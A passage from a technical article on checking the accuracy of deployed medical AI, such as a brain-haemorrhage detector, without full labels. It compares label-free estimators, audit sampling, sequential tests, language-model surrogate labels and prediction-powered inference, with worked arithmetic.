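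CBPE overestimates accuracy when the model is overconfident. Suppose the haemorrhage detector gives 200 scans a month a probability of 95%, and 190 of them do show a haemorrhage. A hospital then installs a scanner that leaves bright streaks on some images, which the detector misclassifies as blood. The detector again gives 200 scans a probability of 95%, but only 140 show a haemorrhage. CBPE still estimates that 95% of these flags are correct, although the true figure has fallen to 70%.

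CBPE would fail in the same way in world B, where the 100 cases are small bleeds instead of calcium but keep the same low probabilities. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) warns that CBPE may understate changes in performance under concept shift, because it captures only the part of the change caused by a different mix of cases. In preliminary experiments on other real-world data, CBPE's estimates were less accurate when there was concept shift.

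A change in prevalence also makes calibrated probabilities wrong. If every flagged head scan had a probability of 32%, CBPE would still estimate a positive predictive value of 32% (the second row of the earlier table) after prevalence had doubled and the true value had reached 50% (the first row). Clinical models lose calibration in practice, as in the nine-year study of kidney-injury models that Guan and colleagues describe.

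### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't need calibrated probabilities. The provider measures accuracy on labeled test cases, then sets a confidence threshold that the same share of those cases exceeds. If the software is right on 900 of 1,000 test scans, and 900 of the 1,000 have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 850 of the next 1,000 field scans exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The estimate is accurate only if the share of cases above the threshold still matches the share of correct outputs.

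In Garg and colleagues' tests on image and text datasets, ATC was usually the most accurate of the methods compared. For natural shifts in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, its average error was 0.8 percentage points, against 6.0 for average confidence. ATC did much worse when the new data contained subtypes absent from the training data. Its average errors on four such datasets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, against 21.6 to 29.9 for average confidence. A bleed detector could have the same problem if its training data lacked a type of bleed.

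Kivimäki and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their simulations. Average confidence followed the true accuracy, while ATC increasingly underestimated it as the shift grew. The two results are compatible, because the simulated scores were calibrated and those in Garg and colleagues' tests often were not. A provider choosing between the methods would need to know whether its model's scores are calibrated, and checking that requires labels.

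Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for a rare condition. If the haemorrhage detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, its accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.5%. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends ATC by setting one threshold for flagged cases and another for unflagged ones. This gives separate estimates of how many flagged and unflagged cases were classified correctly, from which the provider can calculate sensitivity and specificity.

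### Tests on chest X-rays

Flühmann and colleagues compared these methods on three public collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 100,000 images. They trained models on each collection to detect one of three conditions, then estimated the models' performance on unused images from the same collection and on images from the other two. They also tested *difference of confidences*, which takes the performance measured on labeled cases and subtracts any fall in average confidence since then. The table shows the average error in percentage points:

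| Method | Sensitivity, same collection | Sensitivity, other collections | Positive predictive value, same collection | Positive predictive value, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBPE | 12.7 | 12.4 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| ATC, one threshold | 2.5 | 16.0 | 0.8 | 23.6 |
| ATC, two thresholds | 4.0 | 10.5 | 0.9 | 14.8 |
| Difference of confidences, flagged and unflagged cases separately | 2.4 | 18.8 | 0.8 | 15.5 |

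Apart from CBPE, the methods worked well when nothing had changed, which is when a provider least needs them. On other collections, even the best estimate of sensitivity was wrong by 10.5 points on average, which could hide a fall from 90% to 80%.

CBPE did badly even on the same collection, probably because the models were poorly calibrated. The researchers tried two standard ways to recalibrate the scores. One, which adjusts each class separately, greatly reduced the calibration error, but neither consistently improved the estimates. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), however, argues that confidence-based estimates tend to be too optimistic and are least accurate for rare classes, and proposes separate parameters for each class as a remedy. Haemorrhage is the rare class for the haemorrhage detector, so the largest errors would affect the estimate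 of sensitivity.

Flühmann and colleagues then deliberately created two kinds of shift. In the first, they added white bars to the images, mostly those of patients with fluid around the lungs, so that the model learned to rely on the bars. When they reversed the pattern in the test images, the estimates fell less than the model's actual performance did. In the second, they varied the prevalence of the condition from 5% to 95%. ATC and difference of confidences were accurate near the original prevalence of 38% and got worse as prevalence moved away from it. CBPE was accurate only where the scores happened to be well calibrated. The researchers recommend using such estimates together with methods that detect and identify shifts.

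Ranking several models is easier than estimating the accuracy of one. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models on data from new hospitals without using those hospitals' labels. The rank correlation with the models' true performance was as high as 0.943, which for six models means that one pair of adjacent models was swapped. A hospital could use such a ranking to choose a product, but the best of the six may still miss too many cases.

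### Disagreement between models

A provider can also run a second model on the same cases and count how often the two disagree. When two yes-or-no outputs disagree, exactly one is wrong, but when they agree, both may be wrong. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of cases disagree on 18% of cases if their errors are independent, and never disagree if they make exactly the same errors. To estimate accuracy from the disagreement rate, the provider therefore has to make an assumption about how much the models' errors overlap.

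One such method trains two copies of a model from different random starting points and uses their disagreement rate as an estimate of the error rate. In Garg and colleagues' tests on Amazon product reviews, its estimates were off by an average of 17.9 points, compared with 1.6 for ATC.

Fang and colleagues used disagreement to judge individual cases. They trained five models of their own to detect haemorrhage and compared them with an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 head scans:

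| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was a good sign of error, but 138 of the product's 592 errors, or 23%, occurred when all five models agreed with it. Most of these scans showed either very subtle bleeding or something that closely resembled it, so the same features misled all six models. The approach works with a product whose internal workings are secret, but building the five models required up to 18,370 labeled scans. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) objects that training additional models is burdensome, and that many disagreement methods build them from the original model during training, which isn't possible for a user who has only the finished product.

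D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, avoids separate models by generating variants of the software's own predictions. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe three stages:

1. *Train.* The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The average determines the software's output, while random draws from the range give variant predictions.
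2. *Calibrate.* The developer takes many batches of cases similar to the training data. For each batch, a program generates sets of variant predictions, calculates how often each set differs from the software's output, and records the highest rate.
3. *Deploy.* In the field, the program repeats the calculation on each new batch. It raises an alarm if the highest rate exceeds, say, 95% of those recorded during calibration.

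For example, if the highest disagreement rate was below 6% in 95% of the calibration batches, a field batch with a rate of 9% would trigger an alarm. The idea is that the training data allow little disagreement on familiar cases and more on unfamiliar ones. D3M detects possible drops in accuracy but doesn't estimate accuracy itself.

The method comes with mathematical guarantees, but these cover an idealised version that can search through every classifier that performs well on the old data. The real program only samples some variants. In the theory, a shift counts as deteriorating if at least one of those classifiers disagrees with the software more often on the new data than on the old. Three results follow:

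- If the shift is not deteriorating, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level, such as 5%, plus a term that shrinks quickly as the training set grows.
- If the shift is deteriorating and the highest possible disagreement rate has risen, the method will probably detect it, given enough cases. Larger deterioration takes fewer cases to detect.
- If the shift is deteriorating but the highest possible disagreement rate has not risen, the chance of an alarm stays about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many cases the provider collects. Nguyen and colleagues say this is less likely when the original model is accurate.

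To connect disagreement with accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues assume there is no concept shift, meaning that the correct answer for each input hasn't changed. D3M would behave identically in worlds A and B.

Even without concept shift, an alarm doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. According to the paper, it would if disagreement rose by at least twice a bound on the distance between the old and new inputs. But by the paper's own inequalities, disagreement can't rise by more than that bound, so no real shift can meet the condition. The proof in the other direction is sounder. It shows that if accuracy has fallen and the correct answers haven't changed, some classifier disagrees with the software more on the new data than on the old.

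Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where accuracy was known to have fallen, with a false-alarm level of 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and retrains models in the field. The table shows how often each raised an alarm:

| Dataset | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 69% | 82% |
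| Small photographs | 40% | 74% | 83% |
| Microscope images of lymph nodes | 89% | 99% | 96% |

D3M's results on the heart disease records varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 cases. The researchers acknowledge that D3M is noisy on small batches and needs careful tuning.

The researchers also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicted death within 14 days. The model was trained on data from before 2018, and its performance barely changed afterwards. D3M raised few alarms over that later period, fewer than the methods they compared it with. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell and every method detected the change. The first result is more useful, since ordinary drift checks often raise alarms about harmless changes. A simple check of patients' ages would have revealed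 the second shift, but not that it was harmful.

### Early warnings and compliance files

The best argument for these methods is speed. A bank that waits two years to learn whether borrowers default can calculate its model's average confidence the same day. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (2022) points out that labeling by clinical specialists is extremely expensive, and that an unusually low or high estimate at a new hospital could reveal an unidentified risk. Even an inaccurate estimate can serve this purpose, because a sudden 15-point drop at one hospital is a reason to check that hospital's scans.

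The methods can also help decide which cases to label. In Fang and colleagues' data, reviewing 300 scans chosen at random would uncover about 61 of the product's errors, compared with about 105 if the 300 scans were chosen from those on which at least one model disagreed. The provider couldn't use the second figure directly to estimate the product's overall error rate, because the product is more likely to be wrong on those scans. Reviewing only those scans would also miss every error on which the models agreed, so the provider should review some scans where they agreed too.

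*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method for estimating performance as data change gradually. The paper shows that the estimate's error may grow in proportion to the time since the last labels. When the estimate becomes too uncertain, the method requests labels for the cases that contribute most to the uncertainty.

A provider covered by Article 72 of the EU AI Act could state a sensitivity of 90% in its monitoring report every year. If the figure comes from the Rogan–Gladen formula, the provider assumed it and never tested it. A regulator without labels couldn't tell this assumed figure from a measured one. The provider could also try several methods and report the most favorable result, since the same 18% flag rate is compatible with a positive predictive value of 50%, 32% or 25%.

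These are strong reasons not to accept a label-free estimate as proof that a system still meets its declared accuracy. The estimate is still worth calculating, because a fall in it justifies an investigation even if the method is rough. A steady estimate is weak evidence that accuracy has held, because several of the failures described above leave it unchanged.

### What a provider should document

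An estimate can be honest evidence if a reader can see what it depends on. The provider should record:

- the assumption behind the estimate, in plain words, and why it is reasonable for this product and these sites
- where the labeled data behind it came from, when, and how many cases of each kind they included
- the method and its settings, chosen before the provider saw the results
- a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of both the field data and the labeled data
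- the method's errors when the provider tried it on past periods or other hospitals where labels existed, reported separately for sensitivity and positive predictive value
- how much the answer would change under other plausible assumptions
- the date and result of the last comparison with a labeled field sample, and what would prompt another.

For the haemorrhage detector, the entry for the month with an 18% flag rate might read: "Estimated positive predictive value 50% (95% interval 33% to 67%), assuming that sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, as in our pre-sale test of 600 scans. If specificity has instead fallen to 86%, the predictive value is about 25%. We have not yet compared this estimate with labeled field cases." Readers would then know that the next step is to label some scans.

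## Small labeled samples and substitute labels

A provider can test the assumptions behind a label-free estimate by labeling an audit sample, which is a set of field cases chosen by a known rule, such as a random draw. A few hundred labels are enough to measure how often the haemorrhage detector's flags are right. Measuring its sensitivity takes many more, because missed haemorrhages are rare.

### How many labels a random sample needs

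The number of true cases needed to estimate sensitivity is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 139 haemorrhages. Only one head scan in 20 shows a haemorrhage, so the provider would have to label about 2,780 randomly chosen scans to find that many.

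| Margin of error | Haemorrhages needed | Random scans to label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 700 |
| 5 points | 139 | 2,780 |
| 3 points | 385 | 7,700 |
| 2 points | 865 | 17,300 |

If a specialist needs three minutes per scan, 2,780 scans take 139 hours, and twice that if two specialists read each one.

Measuring sensitivity within small groups of patients takes many more labels. To get the same margin for a group that makes up 10% of patients, the provider would need a random sample of 27,800 scans to contain 139 haemorrhages from that group. If the hospital can pick out the group's scans in advance, 2,780 are enough, but five groups would still take 13,900 labels. Comparing groups takes even more labels per group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% sensitivity in one group and 80% in another, the provider needs about 200 haemorrhages from each, or about 4,000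 random scans per group.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged scans separately

The provider knows which scans the software flagged, so it can draw a separate random sample from each group. Suppose specialists label 300 of the month's 1,400 flagged scans and 500 of the 8,600 unflagged ones. They find a haemorrhage in 32% of the flagged sample, which implies about 450 among all the flagged scans, and none in the unflagged sample.

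There may be missed haemorrhages even if a sample of 500 scans contains none. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of drawing 500 scans without a miss is (1 − r)^500. That chance drops to 5% when r is 0.6%, so 0.6% is the upper 95% limit. For 8,600 scans, this means at most about 52 missed haemorrhages a month, so sensitivity is at least 450 / (450 + 52), or about 90%. This calculation treats the 450 as exact. Allowing for chance in both samples lowers the minimum sensitivity to about 86%.

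A detector that only just meets its declared 90% sensitivity misses 50 haemorrhages a month. A sample of 500 unflagged scans would contain about three of them on average, and none only about 5% of the time. With three misses in the sample, the upper limit on missed haemorrhages rises to about 133 a month, and the lower limit on sensitivity falls to 77%. So 500 labels can confirm that a very good detector exceeds 90%, but they usually can't confirm that an adequate one meets it.

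Sampling flagged and unflagged scans separately greatly reduces the number of labels needed to estimate positive predictive value. The 300 flagged scans are enough to estimate it to within about 5 points, whereas a plain random sample would need about 2,100 scans to include 300 flagged ones. Separate sampling helps little with sensitivity, because the misses are scattered through a large pool of unflagged scans. Even with the best split between the two groups, a 5-point margin takes about 2,630 labels, compared with 2,780 for a plain random sample.

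The provider can use the software's scores to reduce the number of labels it needs. Suppose 600 of the unflagged scans scored just below the threshold, and 40 of the 50 misses are among them. If the provider samples those scans more heavily than the rest, about 1,270 labels spread over several months give the same 5-point margin. It must then weight each group's results by the size of the group, or the oversampled scans will make the software look far worse than it is.

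All these figures assume that scans are sampled at random within each group, that the specialists' labels are correct, and that performance stays steady during sampling. Repeat scans of one patient also provide less information than the same number of scans from different patients. Scans on which the software returned an error need to be counted separately because they are neither flagged nor cleared.

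Radiology services run such audits. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, checked a haemorrhage detector on a random selection of urgent head scans from 44 UK hospitals. Four of the seven authors worked for Qure.ai, which makes software of this kind. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports on three products in a city's radiology service, using 1,071 to 1,200 labeled scans for each over more than 15 months. Sensitivities calculated from its counts are 97.4%, 95.4% and 93.3%, each with a margin of error of about 3 points or less. The margins are this small because 21% to 48% of the scans showed a haemorrhage. Positive predictive values from such samples would be much higher than in routine work, and the sensitivities apply to routine work only if the software's output did not influence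 which scans entered the sample.

### Testing every month without extra false alarms

If a provider labels a fresh sample of scans every month and tests each sample with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If it instead adds the new labels to a running total and retests the total each month, the chance still rises, to about 19% after ten tests.

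A sequential test avoids this by setting the alarm threshold for the whole series of looks. The provider keeps a running score E, which starts at 1, and updates it for each haemorrhage in a random audit sample. To test for a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, it multiplies E by

- 0.20 / 0.10 = 2 if the software missed the haemorrhage
- 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89 if the software flagged it.

Each factor is the probability of that result at 80% sensitivity divided by its probability at 90%. The provider raises an alarm if E reaches 20. As long as sensitivity is 90% or better, E does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the provider checks it.

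After 20 haemorrhages with 2 misses, E is about 0.5. With 6 misses it would be 12, and with 7 it would be 28, which triggers the alarm. If sensitivity is 80% from the start, the alarm takes roughly 75 haemorrhages on average to trigger, or 1,500 random scans.

The test takes longer to detect a failure if the software has worked well for a long time beforehand. After 100 haemorrhages at 90% sensitivity, E is typically near 0.025, so it has to climb back. Resetting E to 1 whenever it falls below 1 removes this delay and turns the procedure into a form of CUSUM chart. The provider then no longer has the lifetime limit on false alarms and has to choose a threshold that makes them acceptably rare.

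### Separate tests for changed data and worse performance

Dolin and colleagues propose building all clinical monitoring out of formal tests like these, with one test for whether the data have changed and another for whether the model has become worse. Each starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data contradict it:

| Question | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Have the data changed? | The old and new data have the same distribution |
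| Has performance fallen since before the sale? | The fall is no larger than a tolerance τ |
| Does performance meet its specification? | Performance is at or above a fixed minimum |

The provider chooses the tolerance and the minimum in advance on clinical grounds. Keeping the questions separate prevents the common mistake of treating a new scanner as proof of harm or a stable flag rate as proof of safety. Dolin and colleagues also suggest testing whether the detector now gets different cases wrong. If it improves at one hospital and gets worse at another, its average performance may not change, but comparing which cases it gets wrong could reveal the problem.

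The proposed sequence tests performance only after another test has found a change in the data. If that earlier test uses only inputs and outputs, a pure concept shift will never trigger the performance test. The paper includes a test for concept shift, but that test needs labels from the field.

The choice of null hypothesis also favours the provider. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 80% and the audit sample contains only 20 haemorrhages. A test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that sensitivity is at least 90% only if the detector misses five or more, so it would fail to detect the fall 63% of the time. A company that collects few labels will therefore usually pass. Dolin and colleagues describe the test against pre-sale performance as useful for demonstrating that performance has held up, but failing to find a fall is weak evidence of that. A stricter rule would assume that sensitivity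 is 80% or lower until the data show otherwise. Under that rule, a detector with a true sensitivity of 90% would need about 83 haemorrhages, or 1,660 random scans, for an 80% chance of passing.

The paper lists several other limits of its tests. They assume that cases within each period are independent and come from one distribution, lose power when the data have many dimensions, and don't cover generative AI. The paper still argues for them over the main alternatives. Models that keep learning in use need frequent labels and leave no fixed version to audit. Bayesian change-point methods can date a change but depend on prior assumptions that hospitals rarely have. Conformal methods, which track how uncertain the model's predictions become, tend to react only after performance has declined.

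These are reasonable points in favour of formal tests, but few monitoring proposals have been tried in real conditions. Nirujan and colleagues found that many of the 44 studies they reviewed offered designs or prototypes, while fewer evaluated them in realistic use.

### Labels from radiology reports

A surrogate label is a cheaper substitute for the reference standard. Dolin and colleagues give the examples of billing codes, laboratory results, and 30-day readmission in place of 90-day outcomes. In radiology, the usual surrogate is the written report. A hospital can label every scan for very little money by using a language model to extract from each report whether the radiologist found the condition.

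Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, applied this to 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices, of which Aidoc's detector had flagged 13,569. According to AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, the team checked the language model against 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled. In a further review of 200 cases, every report the model marked as showing a hemorrhage did show one, and 98.8% of those it marked as clear were clear. The labels also helped explain the detector's errors by showing that the odds of a false flag were about seven times as high on Philips scanners.

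*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 200 cases came from the flagged scans. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how well the labels would reveal missed haemorrhages.

Flanders and colleagues found the task harder. They used nine language models to read the reports of 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals that used Viz.ai's detector. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 reports and judged 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to label. On the rest, the best language model had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 72%. Those figures understate its usual accuracy, because the reviewers concentrated on cases where the detector and the language models disagreed. Some errors occurred because the instructions didn't exclude scalp bruises clearly enough, and the models often counted these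 as bleeding inside the skull.

The choice of labeler also changed the detector's apparent performance. Flanders and colleagues measured agreement between the detector and the labels with a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The correlation was 0.522 when GPT-4o supplied the labels and 0.571 when a majority of all nine models did, although the detector's outputs were the same. A provider that switches labelers between two years could therefore report an improvement even if the detector had not improved.

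Substitute labels can work well as an early warning. *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, an abstract on Aidoc's website, covers 11,999 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The language model and the detector disagreed on 373 scans, or 3.1%. Radiologists reviewed the disagreements, and alerts about flagged scans that radiologists had apparently not looked into led to the discovery of four embolisms missing from the reports. If specificity fell by 2 to 3%, the number of disagreements would double or triple, and the system could detect that change in about three weeks.

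A fall in sensitivity would take longer to detect. The scans contained fewer than three embolisms a day, so missing another 10% of them would add about 0.3 disagreements a day to a normal rate of about 0.8.

### How small labeling errors distort sensitivity

Suppose a language model labels all 10,000 head scans in a month and is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It correctly labels 475 of the 500 haemorrhages, but also marks 475 of the 9,500 other scans as haemorrhages. If its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the comparison looks like this:

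| Scans the language model marks as haemorrhage | Number | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real haemorrhages | 475 | 427.5 |
| Labeling errors | 475 | 47.5 |
| Total | 950 | 475 |

The detector appears to catch 475 of 950 haemorrhages, a sensitivity of 50%, but its true sensitivity is 90%. The apparent figure is too low because half of the 950 aren't real haemorrhages, and the detector correctly doesn't flag most of those. If its true sensitivity fell to 80%, the apparent figure would fall only from 50% to 45%. Apparent specificity, by contrast, stays close to 90%.

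Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this effect in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. At 10% prevalence, a perfect detector appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53% when the labeler's specificity was 90%. (The abstract gives the labeler's specificity as 95%, but the paper's formula would then yield 69%.) For rare conditions, the labeler's specificity mattered much more than its sensitivity. At 90% prevalence, its sensitivity mattered more, and a labeler that missed 10% of cases made a perfect detector appear to have a specificity of 53%.

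The detector's errors may also be related to the errors in the labels. For example, the detector and the report's author may both misread the same blurred scan. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst cases for a given amount of labeling error. By their reasoning, the apparent sensitivity in the running example ranges from 45%, if the two sets of errors overlap as little as possible, to 97%, if they overlap as much as possible, so noisy labels can also hide a problem.

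### Correcting the labels

If the provider knows the labeler's error rates, it can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula separately to flagged and unflagged scans. In each group, the share of scans that the labeler marks as haemorrhages replaces the flag rate, and the labeler's sensitivity and specificity replace the detector's.

The language model marks 475 of the 1,400 flagged scans, or 33.9%, as haemorrhages. The corrected share is (0.339 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 32.1%, which gives 450 scans. The model also marks 475 of the 8,600 unflagged scans, or 5.52%, and the same correction reduces these to 50. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 450 / 500, or 90%, which is the correct value.

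The correction works only if the labeler's specificity is known almost exactly. If the true specificity is 95%, the corrected sensitivity is 99% when the provider assumes a specificity of 94.5%, and 82% when it assumes 95.5%. Estimating the specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 human-labeled reports without a haemorrhage.

It takes less work to have people check only the 475 unflagged scans that the language model labeled as haemorrhages. They would find about 47 or 48 real ones. Dividing by the language model's sensitivity of 95% gives an estimate of about 50 missed haemorrhages, and if the sensitivity were really 90%, the estimate would be only 53. However, radiologists may describe small, easily missed bleeds in tentative language, so the language model may miss those more often than others. Checking a random sample of the scans that both the detector and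 the language model classified as clear would help to test this.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a more general correction that doesn't require knowing the labeler's error rates. The provider uses machine labels for many cases and human labels for a random sample, then calculates

estimate = (1 / N) × Σ f(X_j) + (1 / n) × Σ (Y_i − f(X_i)).

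Here f(X) is the machine label (1 for a haemorrhage, 0 for none), Y is the human label, N is the number of cases with only a machine label, and n is the number with both. The first term is the estimate from the machine labels alone, and the second corrects it by the average difference between the human and machine labels.

Suppose people label 1,000 of the 8,600 unflagged scans in a month. The language model marks 50 of the other 7,600 as haemorrhages, or 0.66%. Among the 1,000 labeled scans, it marks 7 and people find 6, so the correction is −0.1 percentage points. The estimated miss rate is 0.56% of unflagged scans, or about 48 missed haemorrhages a month.

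The correction removes the machine's bias whatever its quality, but a poor labeler adds noise. With a true total of 50 missed haemorrhages, the approximate 95% margins would be:

| Labels used | Margin of error, in missed haemorrhages a month |
|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels only | 41 |
| With a labeler of 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity | 25 |
| With a labeler of 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity | 124 |

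Using the good labeler improves the estimate's precision as much as adding well over a thousand human labels would. Using the poor one makes the estimate three times less precise than relying on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by, in effect, multiplying f(X) in both terms by a weight that depends on the quality of the machine labels. When the weight is near zero, the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

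*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the machine labels must not depend on the data used for the correction. If engineers adjust the language model's instructions until it does well on the 1,000 human-labeled reports, its errors on those reports will be smaller than on other reports, and the engineers will need a fresh sample for the correction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels required and notes that planners who count machine labels as real ones will collect too few human labels.

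### Reports written after seeing the software's output

These corrections adjust the machine labels to match the human ones, so any human errors carry over. If the human labelers only re-read reports, the result measures how well the detector agrees with the radiologists, who also miss haemorrhages. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared routine reports with a detector on 4,946 head scans, and a neuroradiologist settled the disagreements. Of 267 confirmed haemorrhages, the reports had missed 29 and the detector 33. Using the reports alone as the reference standard would have counted the detector's correct flags on those 29 as false positives. Nobody re-examined the scans on which both agreed, so any haemorrhage that both missed was not counted.

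The problem gets worse if the radiologist saw the software's output before writing the report. The label then partly depends on the software's answer, which researchers call incorporation bias. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their data, because the radiologists had the detector's results while dictating.

In the running example, suppose radiologists report all 450 haemorrhages that the software flags. Of the 50 it misses, they overlook 20 because the missing flag reassures them. The reports then contain only 480 of the 500 haemorrhages, so even a perfect reading of them would put the software's sensitivity at 450 / 480, or 94%, instead of the true 90%. If its true sensitivity fell to 80% and radiologists overlooked the same proportion of its misses, the estimate would be 400 / 460, or 87%.

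It is unclear how much radiologists defer to such software. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a prospective test of Aidoc's product on nearly 10,000 head scans in Alabama. Radiologists were less accurate with the tool than without it. Misplaced trust in the output could explain this, but there could be other reasons. The safest remedy is for specialists to re-read a random sample of scans without seeing the flags or the original reports. Later scans and surgical records can also help, although hospitals have them only for some patients.

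### Checking generated text

When software drafts a report or a discharge summary, clinicians can label a random sample of drafts by whether each contains a serious error, and the same arithmetic applies. If they find no serious errors in 300 drafts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of serious errors is 1%, so a hospital that produces 10,000 drafts a month could still have up to 100 with a serious error. The clinicians need the patient's record or images as well as the draft.

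Scoring a sample also requires agreed rules. AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports* describes a scheme that 19 people developed for scoring imaging reports rewritten for patients. It grades clarity, content, certainty, tone and verbosity on three-point scales, and radiologists, lay people and ChatGPT-5 all applied it. Such a scheme makes scores easier to compare, but a provider should count dangerous errors separately, because a draft that names the wrong side of the body could still score well on four of the five attributes.

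Repeated benchmarking, one of the options in the FDA's discussion paper, can detect small changes in performance if the provider compares results case by case. Suppose a device's score on 500 fixed cases falls from 90% to 86% after an update to its underlying language model. If the two scores came from separate samples, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. But if 30 answers changed from right to wrong and only 10 from wrong to right, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The result applies only to the kinds of cases in the benchmark.

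Language models can also judge the drafts, so a provider could grade every one. The FDA is paying for a large test of this. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the 18-month contract took effect on 22 June 2026. Cognita will use a "jury" of several language models to grade radiology reports written by both people and AI, covering about a million examinations. The system extends GREEN, an earlier method for finding clinically important differences between a radiologist's report and a generated one. Radiologists will review major disagreements and decide whether the draft, the jury or an ambiguity caused each one.

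A jury helps most if its members make different mistakes. If three models each miss 10% of serious errors independently, a majority vote misses 2.8%. If they all miss the same errors, the vote still misses 10%, and none of those errors reach a radiologist because the models agree. Fang and colleagues' five comparison models shared some of the haemorrhage product's errors, so radiologists should also review a random sample of the reports on which the jury is unanimous.

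That sample would limit the precision of any overall error rate, even with a million machine grades. Suppose radiologists review 2,000 randomly chosen reports and find serious errors in 100. The jury flags 80 of the same reports, including 60 of those 100. Prediction-powered inference would narrow the margin of error only from about 1.0 percentage point to 0.8. The million examinations are more useful for finding where errors cluster, such as in rare diseases or on one manufacturer's scanners. Studies of a few hundred cases can't do this.

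Cognita also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It belongs to Mosaic Clinical Technologies, part of the Radiology Partners group, and develops software that drafts chest X-ray findings for radiologists to review and finalise, according to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*. Such a jury would grade this kind of product. If the final report used as the correct answer began as the software's draft, some of the agreement between them is guaranteed. An independent test would need reports that radiologists wrote without seeing a draft.

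## When outcomes are recorded selectively or changed by the system

The provider chooses which cases to label in an audit sample, but in routine records the software's output often influences which patients get a follow-up test, and sometimes what happens to them afterwards. Thousands of labels from routine records can therefore give a worse estimate of accuracy than a few hundred from randomly chosen cases, even though the larger sample makes the estimate look more reliable.

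### Misses that never come to light

Suppose a specialist confirms every haemorrhage that the detector flags, but nobody checks the unflagged scans. The hospital learns of a missed haemorrhage only if the patient comes back with worse symptoms, which happens in one case in ten. If it calculates sensitivity from the haemorrhages it knows about, it gets these results:

| True sensitivity | Haemorrhages flagged | Haemorrhages missed | Misses that come to light | Apparent sensitivity |
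|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 50 | 5 | 99% |
| 80% | 400 | 100 | 10 | 98% |
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 25 | 91% |

A detector that missed half of all haemorrhages would still appear to meet its declared sensitivity of 90%. More months of data would not reveal the problem, because the same share of misses would stay hidden.

Partial verification bias is easy to overlook when a database has no gaps. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that when an untested patient gets a negative label, the label may reflect the absence of a test rather than the absence of disease. A related bias arises if flagged cases get a better reference test than the others. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

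### Correcting for selective verification

If the provider knows what share of haemorrhages come to light in each group, it can correct the estimate:

sensitivity = (a / v₁) / (a / v₁ + c / v₀).

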